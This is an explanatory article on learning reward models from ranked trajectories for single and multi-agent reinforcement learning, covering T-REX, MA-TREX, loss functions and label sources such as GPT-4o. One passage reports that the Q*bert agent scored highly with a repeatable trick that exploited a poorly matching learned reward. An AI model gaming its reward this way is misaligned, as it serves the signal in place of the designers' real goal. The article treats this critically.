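# Learning reward functions from ranked trajectories in multi-agent reinforcement learning

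## What does it mean to learn a reward from ranked behaviour when several agents act?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. A programmer usually writes the rule that produces these numbers, called the reward function, by hand. An alternative is to learn it from ranked trajectories, which are recordings of behaviour that people or an automatic procedure have ordered from worse to better. A neural network learns to give higher scores to the better recordings, and the agent then trains on the network's scores. The best-known version of this method is for a single agent. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn in the same environment, adds difficulties that don't arise with one agent.

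The standard model of a single agent is the Markov decision process. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, illustrates it with a corridor of three cells. The state is the cell the agent occupies, and the actions are left and right. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The only reward is 1, for entering the right-hand cell. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, such as "always go right". A trajectory is the ordered record of states and actions in one episode. Suppose the agent starts on the left, moves one cell, fails to move on its second step, and reaches the right-hand cell on its third. Its return, the sum of the rewards, is 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, which multiplies a reward by 0.9 for each step after the first, the return is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Training is a search for the policy with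 the highest expected return.

### Several agents in one environment

A Markov game extends this model to several agents. At each step, all the agents choose actions simultaneously, and the next state depends on the combination of their actions, called the joint action. Each agent has its own reward function, and in many versions each observes only part of the state. The kind of game depends mostly on how the reward functions relate to one another, as even single-step games can show.

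In a fully cooperative game every agent receives the same reward. One of Garrido-Merchán's examples gives two agents three actions each and this common payoff:

| | Partner plays 0 | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent plays 0 | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| Agent plays 1 | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| Agent plays 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Both agents do best when both play 0, so their interests don't conflict. They still have a coordination problem, because they incur a penalty of 20 if one plays 0 and the other plays 1.

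Matching pennies is a competitive game. Two agents each show heads or tails, and the first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 to the second if they differ. The prisoner's dilemma is a mixed-motive game, in which the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Two agents each cooperate or defect. Both earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0.

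Agents that share a reward have a best joint policy, but agents with different rewards may not, because what suits one may hurt another. The usual substitute is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both agents would earn more by cooperating. In matching pennies, no pair of fixed choices is stable, and the equilibrium is for both agents to pick heads or tails at random with equal probability. The cooperative game above has three equilibria in fixed choices, worth 10, 6 and 4, so even agents that share a reward can reach a poor equilibrium.

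The Nash gap measures how far a set of policies is from equilibrium. It is the sum of what each agent could gain by changing only its own policy, so it is zero at an equilibrium. If two agents cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma where each would gain 2 by defecting alone, the gap is 2 + 2 = 4. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025), a paper on planning in Markov games, uses this measure.

Training often takes place in a simulator, where the learning algorithm has access to information that the agents will lack later. Centralised training with decentralised execution exploits this. During training the algorithm may use every agent's observations and actions, and afterwards each agent acts on its own observations only. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, describes such methods as the most common in the field. Experiments with learned rewards mostly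 rely on a few standard training algorithms:

- PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), improves a policy in small steps by removing the incentive to move far from the previous policy in one update. MAPPO is its multi-agent version, with one centralised estimate of value for the whole team.
- *QMIX* (2018) learns a value function for each agent and combines them so that the team's value never falls when one agent's value rises. Each agent can then pick its own best action and the team gets the best joint action, as far as the estimates are right.
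- MADDPG, from Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, trains a separate critic (an estimator of expected return) for each agent, with everyone's actions as input. Because the critics are separate, the agents' rewards may conflict.

### From demonstrations to rankings

All of these algorithms need a reward function to start from, and good ones are hard to write. In *TROFI*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) at the game company Electronic Arts wanted computer-controlled characters to behave in human-like and enjoyable ways, but there is no obvious formula for "enjoyable". Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) point out in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the problem is harder with several agents, because the designer needs a set of reward functions that work together. In robot football, for example,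 players rewarded only for their own goals have no reason to pass, but if every player gets the team's reward, one who stands still all match gets as much as the scorer.

A designer can instead show the agents what to do. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the demonstrations and then trains a policy on it. Both tend to leave the agent at about the demonstrator's level. For inverse reinforcement learning, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, attribute this to the usual objective, which is to find a reward function under which the demonstrations look near-optimal. If the demonstrator plays badly, the inferred reward favours playing badly. A reward of zero everywhere also meets this objective,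 because it makes any demonstration optimal, but it is useless for training.

A ranking adds information about which changes in behaviour are improvements. Suppose three recordings show a robot covering one, two and three metres, and a labeller ranks them from worst to best in that order. A reward for forward distance fits this ranking, and would also place an undemonstrated ten-metre run above all three. The zero reward does not fit, because it would score the recordings equally. But if the robot also stayed upright longer in each better run, a reward for staying upright would fit the same ranking.

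### The Bradley–Terry model and T-REX

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) replaced the reward function with a model learned from a person's comparisons of pairs of trajectory segments, made while the agent trains. Brown and colleagues objected that this takes thousands of labels and constant human supervision. Their method, T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), needs only a set of ranked demonstrations at the start. It does not need the demonstrator's actions, because its reward model scores states alone.

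Both methods turn comparisons into a training signal with a formula that goes back to work on paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the chance of preferring trajectory B to trajectory A depends only on the difference between their returns, R(B) and R(A):

P(B preferred to A) = exp(R(B)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(B) − R(A)))]

T-REX computes each return by summing the reward model's outputs over the states in the trajectory. The loss for a pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the labeller's choice, and training adjusts the network to lower the total loss over all pairs.

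Suppose the labeller preferred B to A, and the reward model currently gives B's four states rewards of 1, 0, 2 and 1, and A's four states rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 0. The returns are 4 for B and 2 for A, so the predicted probability of preferring B is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88, and the loss is about 0.13. If the labeller had preferred A, the probability of that choice would have been 0.12 and the loss about 2.13. Equal returns would have given a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. Training therefore adjusts the network much more for pairs the model gets wrong than for pairs it already gets right.

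Returns of 104 and 102 would have produced the same loss as 4 and 2, since only the difference counts. Because the loss uses only each trajectory's total, it would not change if B's whole return came from its last state. The network therefore needs many comparisons to learn which states matter. The formula also simplifies human judgement, and *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes it as a widely used approximation.

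A short ranking provides few comparisons. Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari video games with 12 recordings per game, saved at intervals while a PPO agent was learning to play. Twelve recordings make only 66 pairs, so the researchers cut them into partial trajectories. For seven of the games, they sampled 6,000 pairs of segments, each between 50 and 100 observations long. They labelled each pair according to the ranking of the full trajectories the segments came from. Some of these labels are bound to be wrong, because a good game has poor stretches. To reduce these errors, they never compared a late part of a worse game with an early part of a better one. They also hid the on-screen score and the number of lives from the reward model. Then they trained a new PPO agent on the learned reward.

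That agent beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, and in four it more than doubled the score. In Breakout the best demonstration scored 32, a cloning method reached 13, and T-REX averaged 221. In Hero, T-REX scored 0 against a best demonstration of 13,235. The most spectacular result, 32,346 against 800 in Q\*bert, is weak evidence for extrapolation: the learned reward tracked the true score poorly in that game, and the agent had found a repeatable trick for making an enemy jump off the edge. Breakout is better evidence, since there the learned reward went on matching the true score well beyond the range of the demonstrations. The figures are the best averages among three training runs, and the rankings came from the true game scores, so they show what the method can do with correct labels. (It also tolerated a modest share of wrong ones.)

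More recently, TROFI (Sestini and colleagues) applied T-REX to offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded play without acting in the environment. The user ranks some of the recorded trajectories and fits a T-REX reward model to the ranking. The model then assigns rewards to the whole dataset, and an offline algorithm, TD3+BC, trains the policy on it. TD3+BC favours actions with high estimated value but penalises departures from the recorded ones.

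On 12 standard datasets of simulated robots running and hopping, policies trained on the learned reward did about as well overall as policies trained on the true reward. Ranking 5% of the trajectories was often enough, which for one dataset meant ten trajectories. On some datasets, policies trained on the learned reward did better. Sestini and colleagues attribute this to the training algorithm, which could predict future returns more easily under the learned reward. On one dataset, just rescaling the true reward also raised performance.

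These results are a little weaker than they look. The rankings came automatically from the true episode rewards, not from people. The main scores also use the share of ranked trajectories that worked best on each dataset in preliminary runs. In the 3D game environment, the test closest to the intended use, TROFI scored 34.5 and the true reward 34.4, but plain cloning scored 33.8 and a constant reward 33.1. Because a constant reward does nearly as well as the true one there, this environment is a poor test of a learned reward's quality.

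### What several agents add

T-REX and TROFI both deal with one agent. With several agents, the labeller has to rank joint behaviour, and Amato notes that the joint action and observation spaces grow exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has five actions, two agents have 25 joint actions and ten agents have nearly ten million. No practical set of ranked trajectories covers more than a small fraction of these spaces, so the reward model has to extrapolate to the rest. Policy training also becomes harder. Lowe and colleagues consider N agents who each pick one of two actions at random and earn a reward only if all the actions match. The chance that a single sample moves the policies in the right direction is proportional to 0.5 to the power N.

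Co-players also change as they learn. An agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process while the others keep their policies fixed, but once they are learning too, the same action in the same state can lead to different results early and late in training. A critic that takes every agent's action as input, as in MADDPG, partly addresses this, because the next state depends on the joint action in the same way throughout training. As policies change, ranked trajectories from early in training show combinations of behaviour that the agents may have abandoned, and lack those they have adopted since.

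Even a perfect reward does not ensure that the team finds its best policy. In Garrido-Merchán's cooperative game, an agent whose partner still plays at random receives an average reward of −3.33 for action 0, −4.67 for action 1 and 1.33 for action 2. Agents that learn independently from these averages settle on action 2 and receive 4 instead of 10. So when a team trained on a learned reward does badly, the reward is only one possible cause.

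The learned reward also depends on whose preferences the ranking expresses. In a fully cooperative game, one ranking can serve every agent, and MA-TREX, which extends T-REX to teams, fits a single shared reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, there are at least three ways to rank the same four outcomes. Each agent puts its own lone defection first, then mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, and its own lone cooperation last, so the two agents disagree about which outcomes are best and worst. An outside labeller who adds up the payoffs puts mutual cooperation first with 6, the two lopsided outcomes next with 5 each, and mutual defection last with 2. If both agents train on a reward that fits the outsider's ranking, the dilemma disappears, because each now does better by cooperating whatever the other does. But if each agent has an owner who still collects the original payoffs, either owner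 could earn 5 instead of 3 by swapping in an agent that defects.

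## How does a ranking of team behaviour become one shared reward?

The simplest way to learn a reward for a team with a common goal is to treat the team as a single agent. A labeller ranks recordings of the whole team's behaviour, one reward model learns to score the team's overall situation, and all the agents train on its scores. *MA-TREX* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to extend T-REX to several agents in this way.

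### From joint trajectories to trained agents

In cooperative navigation, one of the tasks that Huang and colleagues used, three agents move around a flat area and must cover three landmarks without bumping into each other. The task comes from the Multi Particle Environments, a set of small simulated worlds. In the current version, an episode lasts 25 steps by default, according to Farama Foundation's *MPE* documentation.

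The method first combines the three agents' separate 25-step records into one joint trajectory. This trajectory has 25 global states, each containing the data on all three agents at one step. The labeller compares only joint trajectories, so if one agent got in the way during an otherwise good episode, its behaviour is ranked as highly as its teammates'.

The reward model takes a global state and outputs one number. The sum of these numbers over the episode is the team's return. In MA-TREX, the reward model is a neural network that receives the raw state. As a simpler example, suppose a model adds 0.04 for every landmark covered in a state and deducts 0.02 for every collision. In episode B, the agents cover 30 landmarks, counting a landmark once for each step it is covered, and collide once. The return is 30 × 0.04 − 1 × 0.02 = 1.18. In episode A, they cover 20 landmarks and collide six times,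 for a return of 0.68. If the labeller preferred B, the model already ranks this pair correctly, with a gap of 0.5.

A loss function turns the gap into a number that training tries to reduce. Let d be the return of the preferred trajectory minus the return of the other one, so that d is negative when the model has the pair the wrong way round. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Reward Functions for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems*, set out the two standard objectives for joint trajectories:

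cross-entropy loss = ln(1 + exp(−d))

margin loss = max(0, 1 − d)

The cross-entropy loss is the same Bradley–Terry loss that T-REX uses, and MA-TREX uses it too. The margin loss is zero once the better trajectory leads by at least 1. Below that it rises in a straight line. The slopes in this table show how fast each loss falls as the gap widens, and so how strongly a pair pulls on the model:

| Gap d | Cross-entropy loss | Cross-entropy slope | Margin loss | Margin slope |
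| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 (wrong order) | 2.13 | 0.88 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

Training then adjusts each of the model's weights in proportion to the loss's slope times the difference between the episodes. Episode B has ten more covered landmarks than episode A and five fewer collisions. With a step size of 0.01, the cross-entropy loss raises the weight on landmarks by 0.01 × 0.38 × 10, from 0.04 to about 0.08, and lowers the weight on collisions from −0.02 to about −0.04, which widens the gap from 0.5 to 0.97. The margin loss has a steeper slope here, so it moves the weights further, to 0.14 and −0.07, and the gap becomes 1.75. Under the margin loss, the pair then has no further effect on the model unless other pairs push the gap below 1 again.

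Both updates credit landmarks and collisions, although either factor alone would explain the labeller's choice. Only other comparisons can separate the two factors, such as one in which the team covered more landmarks but also collided more often. Like T-REX, MA-TREX gets extra pairs by cutting segments out of the trajectories, but short segments don't always contain enough information. In the racing game Enduro, Brown and colleagues found that agents trained on short segments failed to score any points, so the researchers had to compare whole games.

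The trained reward model replaces the hand-written reward. Huang and colleagues train the team with MADDPG, and at every step each agent receives the model's score for the current global state. Agents that observe only part of that state can still learn from the score because training is centralised.

The two stages total rewards slightly differently. The reward model learns from undiscounted sums, but the agents maximise a discounted sum. With a discount factor of 0.95, for example, a reward at the last of 25 steps counts only 0.29 times as much as a reward at the first. The agents may therefore prefer an episode with high early rewards to one with a higher undiscounted total, which would have ranked above it.

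### Choosing between the losses

The two losses have different justifications. *A Log-linear Gradient Descent Algorithm for Unbalanced Binary Classification* (2023) traces the logistic loss, which is the cross-entropy loss for a pair, to maximum likelihood. It describes margin losses as geometric, with a margin that the user can tune or leave at a default of 1. The cross-entropy loss therefore rests on an assumption about how labellers choose, while the margin loss only requires the higher-ranked trajectory to outscore the other by the margin.

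This matters when a labeller is inconsistent. Suppose the labeller prefers B to A in 70% of repeated comparisons. The cross-entropy loss is then lowest at a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If the share rises to 90%, it is lowest at a gap of 2.2. The margin loss is lowest at a gap of 1 in both cases. A reward model fitted with cross-entropy can reflect how one-sided the preference was, if the data contain repeated or similar comparisons. If a fixed formula produces the ranking, the same pair always gets the same label and this advantage mostly disappears.

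The slope of the cross-entropy loss is 1 / (1 + exp(d)), which falls gradually from almost 1 for badly misordered pairs to almost 0 for pairs with a large correct gap. It is 0.88 at a gap of −2 and 0.5 at a gap of 0, so the largest gradients come from badly misordered pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which covers the same loss for language models, puts them at pairs with similar scores, but that is true only among correctly ordered pairs. The margin loss has the same slope for every pair below the margin, whether badly misordered or nearly right, and zero slope for every pair above it.

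Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues expect cross-entropy's smoother gradients to make training more stable and to handle noisy rankings better. The benefit with noisy rankings is probably modest, because a wrong label on an obvious pair has a slope close to 1 under either loss. They also say that cross-entropy may take more computation because of its exponentials. This seems unlikely to matter much, because comparing two 1,000-step trajectories already requires scoring 2,000 states with the reward model before the loss is computed.

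The cross-entropy and margin losses are still similar. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes the function ln(1 + exp(x)) as a smooth approximation to the sharp corner in a margin loss. With x = −d, this function is the cross-entropy loss, which approximates a margin loss with a margin of zero. The textbook *Machine Learning* (2018) calls the corner a disadvantage because the loss has no derivative there, so simple gradient descent does not strictly apply. This disadvantage is minor for a neural network. The robot experiments in T-REX used networks whose units have the same kind of corner, and ordinary training methods could still train them.

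Whether training can get stuck short of the best fit depends more on the reward model than on the loss. In the landmark example, the gap for the pair is 10 times the landmark weight minus 5 times the collision weight. Whenever the reward is a weighted sum of features, every gap is a linear function of the weights, and both losses are convex. With a convex loss, if no small change to the weights lowers the loss, no other weights will. With a neural network, the gap is not linear in the weights, and neither loss is convex. Two training runs on the same ranking can then produce different reward models. MA-TREX uses a neural network, so it is not guaranteed to find the best fit.

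Neither loss sets a meaningful scale for the reward. If a linear model already orders every pair correctly, doubling its weights turns a gap of 2 into a gap of 4 and cuts the cross-entropy loss from 0.13 to 0.02 without changing the order of the trajectories. *Iterative regularization in classification via hinge loss diagonal descent* (2022) notes that because the logistic loss never reaches zero, it has no minimiser and gradient descent diverges. In practice, engineers stop training early or penalise large weights. The margin loss can reach zero, but such a model can get it there just by scaling up its rewards. A margin of 1 is hard to meet only if something, such as a penalty, keeps the rewards small.

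The level of the reward is just as arbitrary, since preferences identify a reward only through differences in return, as *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out. This is harmless if all episodes have the same length, as they do by default in the particle environments. If agents can end an episode early, adding 1 to the reward at each step would encourage them to prolong it, and subtracting 1 would encourage them to finish quickly. Comparing segments of equal length cannot reveal this error.

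In these basic forms, both losses also ignore how much better one trajectory was than the other. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) shows that a pair of trajectories that barely differ in quality can dominate training if the model ranks them in the wrong order. Designers can correct for this with a weight or an adjustable margin if they have scores as well as a ranking.

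### What MA-TREX achieved

Huang and colleagues tested the method on three cooperative tasks from the particle environments: navigation; communication, in which a speaker guides a listener to a landmark; and reference, in which both agents speak and listen. The current version of the reference task, described in Farama Foundation's *Simple Reference*, has three landmarks, and each agent's target is known only to the other agent.

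They trained teams with MADDPG on the true reward, stopping after 500, 1,000 or 1,500 training steps to produce demonstrations of varying quality. They collected 1,500 labelled pairs of trajectories from each team. They fitted a reward model to the pairs, trained a new team on it, and measured that team's average true reward over 500 episodes.

The baselines were MA-GAIL and MA-AIRL, which learn from demonstrations without rankings. MA-GAIL, from *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018), trains a classifier for each agent to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's, and rewards the learner for behaviour that the classifier labels as the demonstrator's. MA-AIRL, from Yu and colleagues, works similarly but structures the classifier so that a reward function can be extracted for each agent.

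The direct comparison covered two of the tasks. In cooperative navigation, MA-TREX did clearly better than the demonstrator trained for 1,000 steps. In the other task, it also surpassed the one trained for only 500. The 1,500-step demonstrators already performed close to the best possible level, and MA-TREX did not significantly improve on them. MA-GAIL and MA-AIRL usually performed about as well as the demonstrator.

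The 500-step demonstrator in cooperative navigation was too poor for any of the three methods to produce an effective team, though MA-TREX did better than the other two. A ranking of bad episodes can show which are less bad, and a reward model can sometimes extrapolate from that to better behaviour. But if the agents hardly ever cover the landmarks together, the comparisons contain little information about what success looks like.

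MA-GAIL and MA-AIRL do much better with good demonstrations. Yu and colleagues gave them 200 expert episodes of cooperative navigation, where the experts' average return was −43.2 and random agents' was −391.3. MA-AIRL reached −47.5 and MA-GAIL −52.8. In cooperative communication, both came within about 0.1 of the experts' −12.7. So MA-TREX's advantage is specific to mediocre demonstrations, and it comes from rankings, which the other methods did not receive. The comparison shows that rankings are useful, but not that MA-TREX uses them better than another ranking-based method would.

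Huang and colleagues present the method as relying on people to rank the recordings, but they don't describe any human labellers in the experiments. The labels appear to have come from the simulator's true returns, as in the main T-REX experiments, and if so, they contained no mistakes. Huang and colleagues also don't report repeated training runs, although reinforcement learning results often vary between runs.

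### Repeating the process

Huang and colleagues added an iterative version of the method to reduce its dependence on the original demonstrator. The team trained on the first reward model produces new episodes while it learns. A labeller compares 500 new pairs from these episodes, a new reward model learns from these comparisons, and the team trains again. If the first reward model brought even a moderate improvement, the new episodes show better behaviour than the original ones, so the next model has better examples.

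Each new model inherits the first half of the previous network's layers. These layers are meant to extract useful features from the global state, such as how far the agents are from the landmarks, that stay relevant as the team improves. The new model should then mainly have to relearn how to value those features. Huang and colleagues credit this inheritance with cutting the number of pairs per round from 1,500 to 500.

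The agents' reward is a weighted sum of the outputs of all the reward models so far, with a weight of 0.5 on the newest. Suppose that in the third round the two older models have weights of 0.25 each, and the three models, from oldest to newest, score a state at 2, 4 and 6. The reward is 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.5. Keeping the older models may prevent sudden changes in the reward, but it also preserves some of their mistakes, and half of the weight stays on models fitted to earlier and usually worse play.

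Another weakness of the sum is that the cross-entropy loss does not fix the scale of each model's outputs. A model whose outputs are ten times larger than the others' will dominate the sum whatever its assigned weight. To avoid this, Brown and colleagues divided each network's output by its standard deviation before averaging five reward networks in their robot experiments. Huang and colleagues do not mention a similar correction.

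After one iteration, teams that started from the 500-step demonstrators were still far below the level reached with the true reward in cooperative navigation and cooperative reference. Within three iterations, MA-TREX roughly reached that level on all three tasks with all the demonstrators. The predicted returns also followed the true returns more closely with each iteration. These results are the best evidence that a poor demonstrator need not limit how well the final team performs.

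It is less clear what caused the gain. Three rounds use 2,500 labelled pairs (1,500 + 500 + 500), and Huang and colleagues did not test a single round with 2,500 pairs from the original demonstrator. Some of the gain may come from having more labels, though more pairs of uniformly bad episodes would probably not have helped much in navigation. Huang and colleagues also did not train the later models from scratch on the same 500 pairs, which would have shown how much the inherited layers contribute.

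The iterative form needs new labels every round. A simulator with a known reward can generate them automatically, but a person would have to compare another 500 pairs after each round. This brings back part of the repeated supervision that T-REX had removed. Huang and colleagues list learning without new labels as future work.

### What one score for the whole team leaves out

Like a hand-written team reward, a learned one gives an idle agent as much reward as its teammates. If two agents in cooperative navigation each settle on a landmark while the third wanders around, training also reinforces the wandering. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Policy Gradients with Sub-optimal Demonstration* (2018) calls credit assignment, or working out how much each agent contributed, a crucial challenge when agents act simultaneously and share one value. MA-TREX leaves this to the policy-training algorithm. Its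 labels can't help because they compare whole teams and don't show which agent made the difference. But individual rewards, according to the 2018 paper, often fail to encourage an agent to sacrifice itself for the team.

A single shared reward also cannot represent agents' different interests, which may exist even in the cooperative tasks. In the current version of cooperative reference, each agent's default reward is half its own result plus half the average result of both agents. If one agent stands on its target and the other is 2 units from its own, the average distance is 1. With distance counted as a penalty, the first agent receives −0.5 and the second −1.5. A shared reward could give both agents the average of −1, but it would not show that the second agent has more to gain from moving.

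A single shared reward is a bigger problem in competitive games. Yu and colleagues also tested MA-AIRL on keep-away, a task in which one agent tries to reach a landmark and an adversary tries to stop it. If both agents shared a reward that rose when the first agent reached the landmark, the adversary would learn to let it through. MA-AIRL can handle this task because it learns a separate reward for each agent.

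## Where do the rankings come from, and how is each comparison weighted?

The labels in the MA-TREX experiments appear to have come from the simulator, not from people, which is normal in multi-agent research. *O-MAPL* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) reported that no human-labelled preference datasets existed for multi-agent reinforcement learning, so it produced labels with a script and with a language model. *MisoDICE* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) used the same two kinds of labeller. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) ranked episodes with a formula. None of these four studies describes a human labeller.

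Single-agent research often lacks human labellers too. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites a review of work from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half of the new preference-based algorithms were tested with people other than their authors.

The possible sources of labels differ in what they cost and what they assume:

| Source | Main cost | Main assumption | Multi-agent studies |
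| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People comparing pairs | Watching two recordings per label | People judge joint behaviour consistently | None of the four |
| People rating recordings | Watching one recording per label | A rating keeps its meaning throughout | None of the four |
| True return | Almost nothing in a simulator | A correct reward function already exists | MisoDICE, apparently MA-TREX |
| Stage of training | Keeping recordings from several stages | Better-trained teams produce better episodes | O-MAPL |
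| Formula for group outcomes | Designing the formula and running it | The formula measures what the designer wants | Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues |
| Language model | About a tenth of a US cent per label | A text summary contains what matters | O-MAPL, MisoDICE |

### Scripts and formulas

Labels from the true return take no annotation effort and are perfectly consistent, but they require the reward function that the method is supposed to replace. They are useful mainly in experiments that test whether a learned reward can recover a known one. Even there, a higher return does not always mean better teamwork. Bui and colleagues warn that agents in StarCraft battles may collect reward by attacking constantly and then lose because they neglected their health and positions.

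The script in O-MAPL ranks recordings without using the return. The recordings come from teams at different stages of training and are stored in separate datasets, such as poor, medium and expert. The script ranks whichever recording comes from the better dataset higher. This is simple, but it places a strong team's worst episode above a weak team's best one. The script also can't order two recordings from the same dataset, which rules out about a third of all possible pairs when there are three datasets of equal size.

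A formula can rank episodes by qualities that the environment's reward leaves out. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues use a score for how well a group's welfare withstands a disruption. To calculate it, they need the full state of the environment, the time of the disruption and a comparison run without the disruption. The designer still has to define good behaviour, but for a whole episode instead of every step. This can be easier because a quality such as fair sharing is hard to see in a single step.

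### A language model as the judge

Bui and colleagues tested language-model labels on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles in which each agent controls one unit and the team fights the game's built-in opponent. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared 2,000 pairs of recordings for each of 19 battles. The procedure follows DPM, an earlier method in which a language model also compares the agents with one another.

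Bui and colleagues' O-MAPL prompt asks GPT-4o to act as an honest judge and describes the battle, for example five allied Marines against six enemy Marines. It gives the objective as defeating every enemy while keeping as many allies alive as possible. For each recording, it lists the units' final health, each side's deaths and total remaining health, and the number of steps. The instructions favour healthy allies and damaged enemies, and prefer the shorter recording if the two are otherwise similar. GPT-4o answers 1 or 2 for the better recording, or 0 if they seem about equal, and gives no explanation.

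In the sample prompt, the first recording ends after 28 steps with two allies alive and one enemy on 4% health. The second ends after 23 steps with all the allies dead and two enemies alive. Under the instructions, the first clearly ranks higher. GPT-4o is therefore mostly applying a rule the researchers wrote in English. It is given the outcome of each battle but no information about how the battle unfolded.

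All 38,000 labels cost $42.53. The method needs an environment whose final state makes sense as text. Bui and colleagues couldn't use it on Multi-Agent MuJoCo, where several agents control different joints of one simulated robot, because the states there don't include readable facts such as health or deaths.

In MisoDICE, Bui and colleagues used the labels to find good recordings in a mixed collection. For each battle they shuffled 200 expert recordings with 1,000 poor ones and hid which were which. The procedure then has five steps:

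1. Draw 2,000 random pairs and have GPT-4o or a script label them. The script prefers the recording with the higher true return.
2. Train O-MAPL, which learns the values of states and actions directly from preferences, on these labels.
3. Recover a reward for each recorded step by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the value of the action taken.
4. Add up the rewards in each recording and rank all 1,200 recordings by the totals.
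5. Treat the top 200 as expert demonstrations and train a team to imitate them, with the whole collection as supporting data.

Each recording appears in an average of only 3.3 labelled pairs, far too few to rank it directly. The fitted model makes up for the missing comparisons by giving similar rewards to similar states, which can also outweigh some mistaken labels.

The next table gives average percentage win rates over the 19 battles. The first three rows are from the O-MAPL experiments, where the script ranked trajectories by stage of training. The last row is from MisoDICE, where the script ranked them by true return.

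| Training method | Script labels | GPT-4o labels | Battles in which GPT-4o labels did better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O-MAPL | 35.1 | 38.5 | 18 of 19 |
| Reward model first, then policy training | 24.4 | 29.5 | 19 of 19 |
| Cloning the preferred recordings | 25.8 | 29.9 | 19 of 19 |
| MisoDICE | 6.4 | 7.4 | 16 of 19 |

In the O-MAPL experiments, the standard deviation of the win rate in a single battle was often above 20 points, so any one battle is weak evidence that GPT-4o labels are better than script labels. In the five-against-five Protoss battle, for example, O-MAPL won 54.3% of the time with script labels and 61.5% with GPT-4o labels, with a standard deviation of about 24 points for each. The consistent improvement across battles and training methods is much stronger evidence. Even plain behavior cloning improved with GPT-4o labels, so the trajectories GPT-4o preferred were probably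 better examples of play, and not just better suited to one algorithm.

But the script was a weak baseline because it used only the dataset each recording came from, while GPT-4o had information about how the battle ended. A script that applied the prompt's instructions to the same health and death figures would be a fairer test, and might do as well as GPT-4o.

MisoDICE comes closer to such a test because its script used the true return. The advantage of GPT-4o's labels over the script's fell to one percentage point, with GPT-4o doing worse in one battle and equally well in two. Labels from the smaller GPT-4o-mini led to an average win rate of 4.6% and did worse than the script's in all 19 battles. The choice of language model therefore mattered more than the choice between GPT-4o and the script. Newer models are much stronger than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but they still can't recover information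 that the prompt leaves out.

Bui and colleagues also ran MisoDICE using the true expert and poor labels, which were otherwise hidden. The average return over the 19 battles was 10.1, against 9.7 with GPT-4o labels, so labelling errors lowered the return relatively little. The number of recordings treated as expert mattered more. In the five-against-five Protoss battle, the win rate was 20.7% with the top 200, 8.9% with the top 50 and 10.1% with the top 400. The best setting, 200, was the number of expert recordings the researchers had put in. Someone with a real unlabelled collection would not know this number and would probably get worse results.

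### Ratings instead of comparisons

With ratings, a person watches one recording at a time and puts it in a class such as bad, neutral or good. Kharyal and colleagues turn these ratings into rankings with a method called R4 (ranked return regression for reinforcement learning). They have tested it only on single agents, but the rating step doesn't depend on the number of agents.

R4 repeatedly draws one recording from each class, which gives a small ranking without ties. The reward model predicts a return for each recording, and a sorting procedure converts the returns into ranks, starting from 0 for the lowest. The loss is the average squared difference between these ranks and the ratings. For example, if three recordings have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1² + 0² + 1²) / 3, or about 0.67.

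R4 uses "soft" ranks, which change gradually as the returns change. Ordinary ranks would provide no useful gradient for training, because a small change in the reward model usually leaves them unchanged. For returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the ordinary ranks are 1, 0 and 2, while the soft ranks might be 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

Ratings use a viewer's time efficiently. If someone rates 100 recordings and puts 20 in each of five classes, the ratings imply an order for 4,000 pairs. Watching 100 recordings two at a time gives only 50 direct comparisons. But each of those 4,000 pairs depends on the person applying the same standard throughout. The theoretical guarantees for R4 assume error-free ratings, with each class covering its own range of returns.

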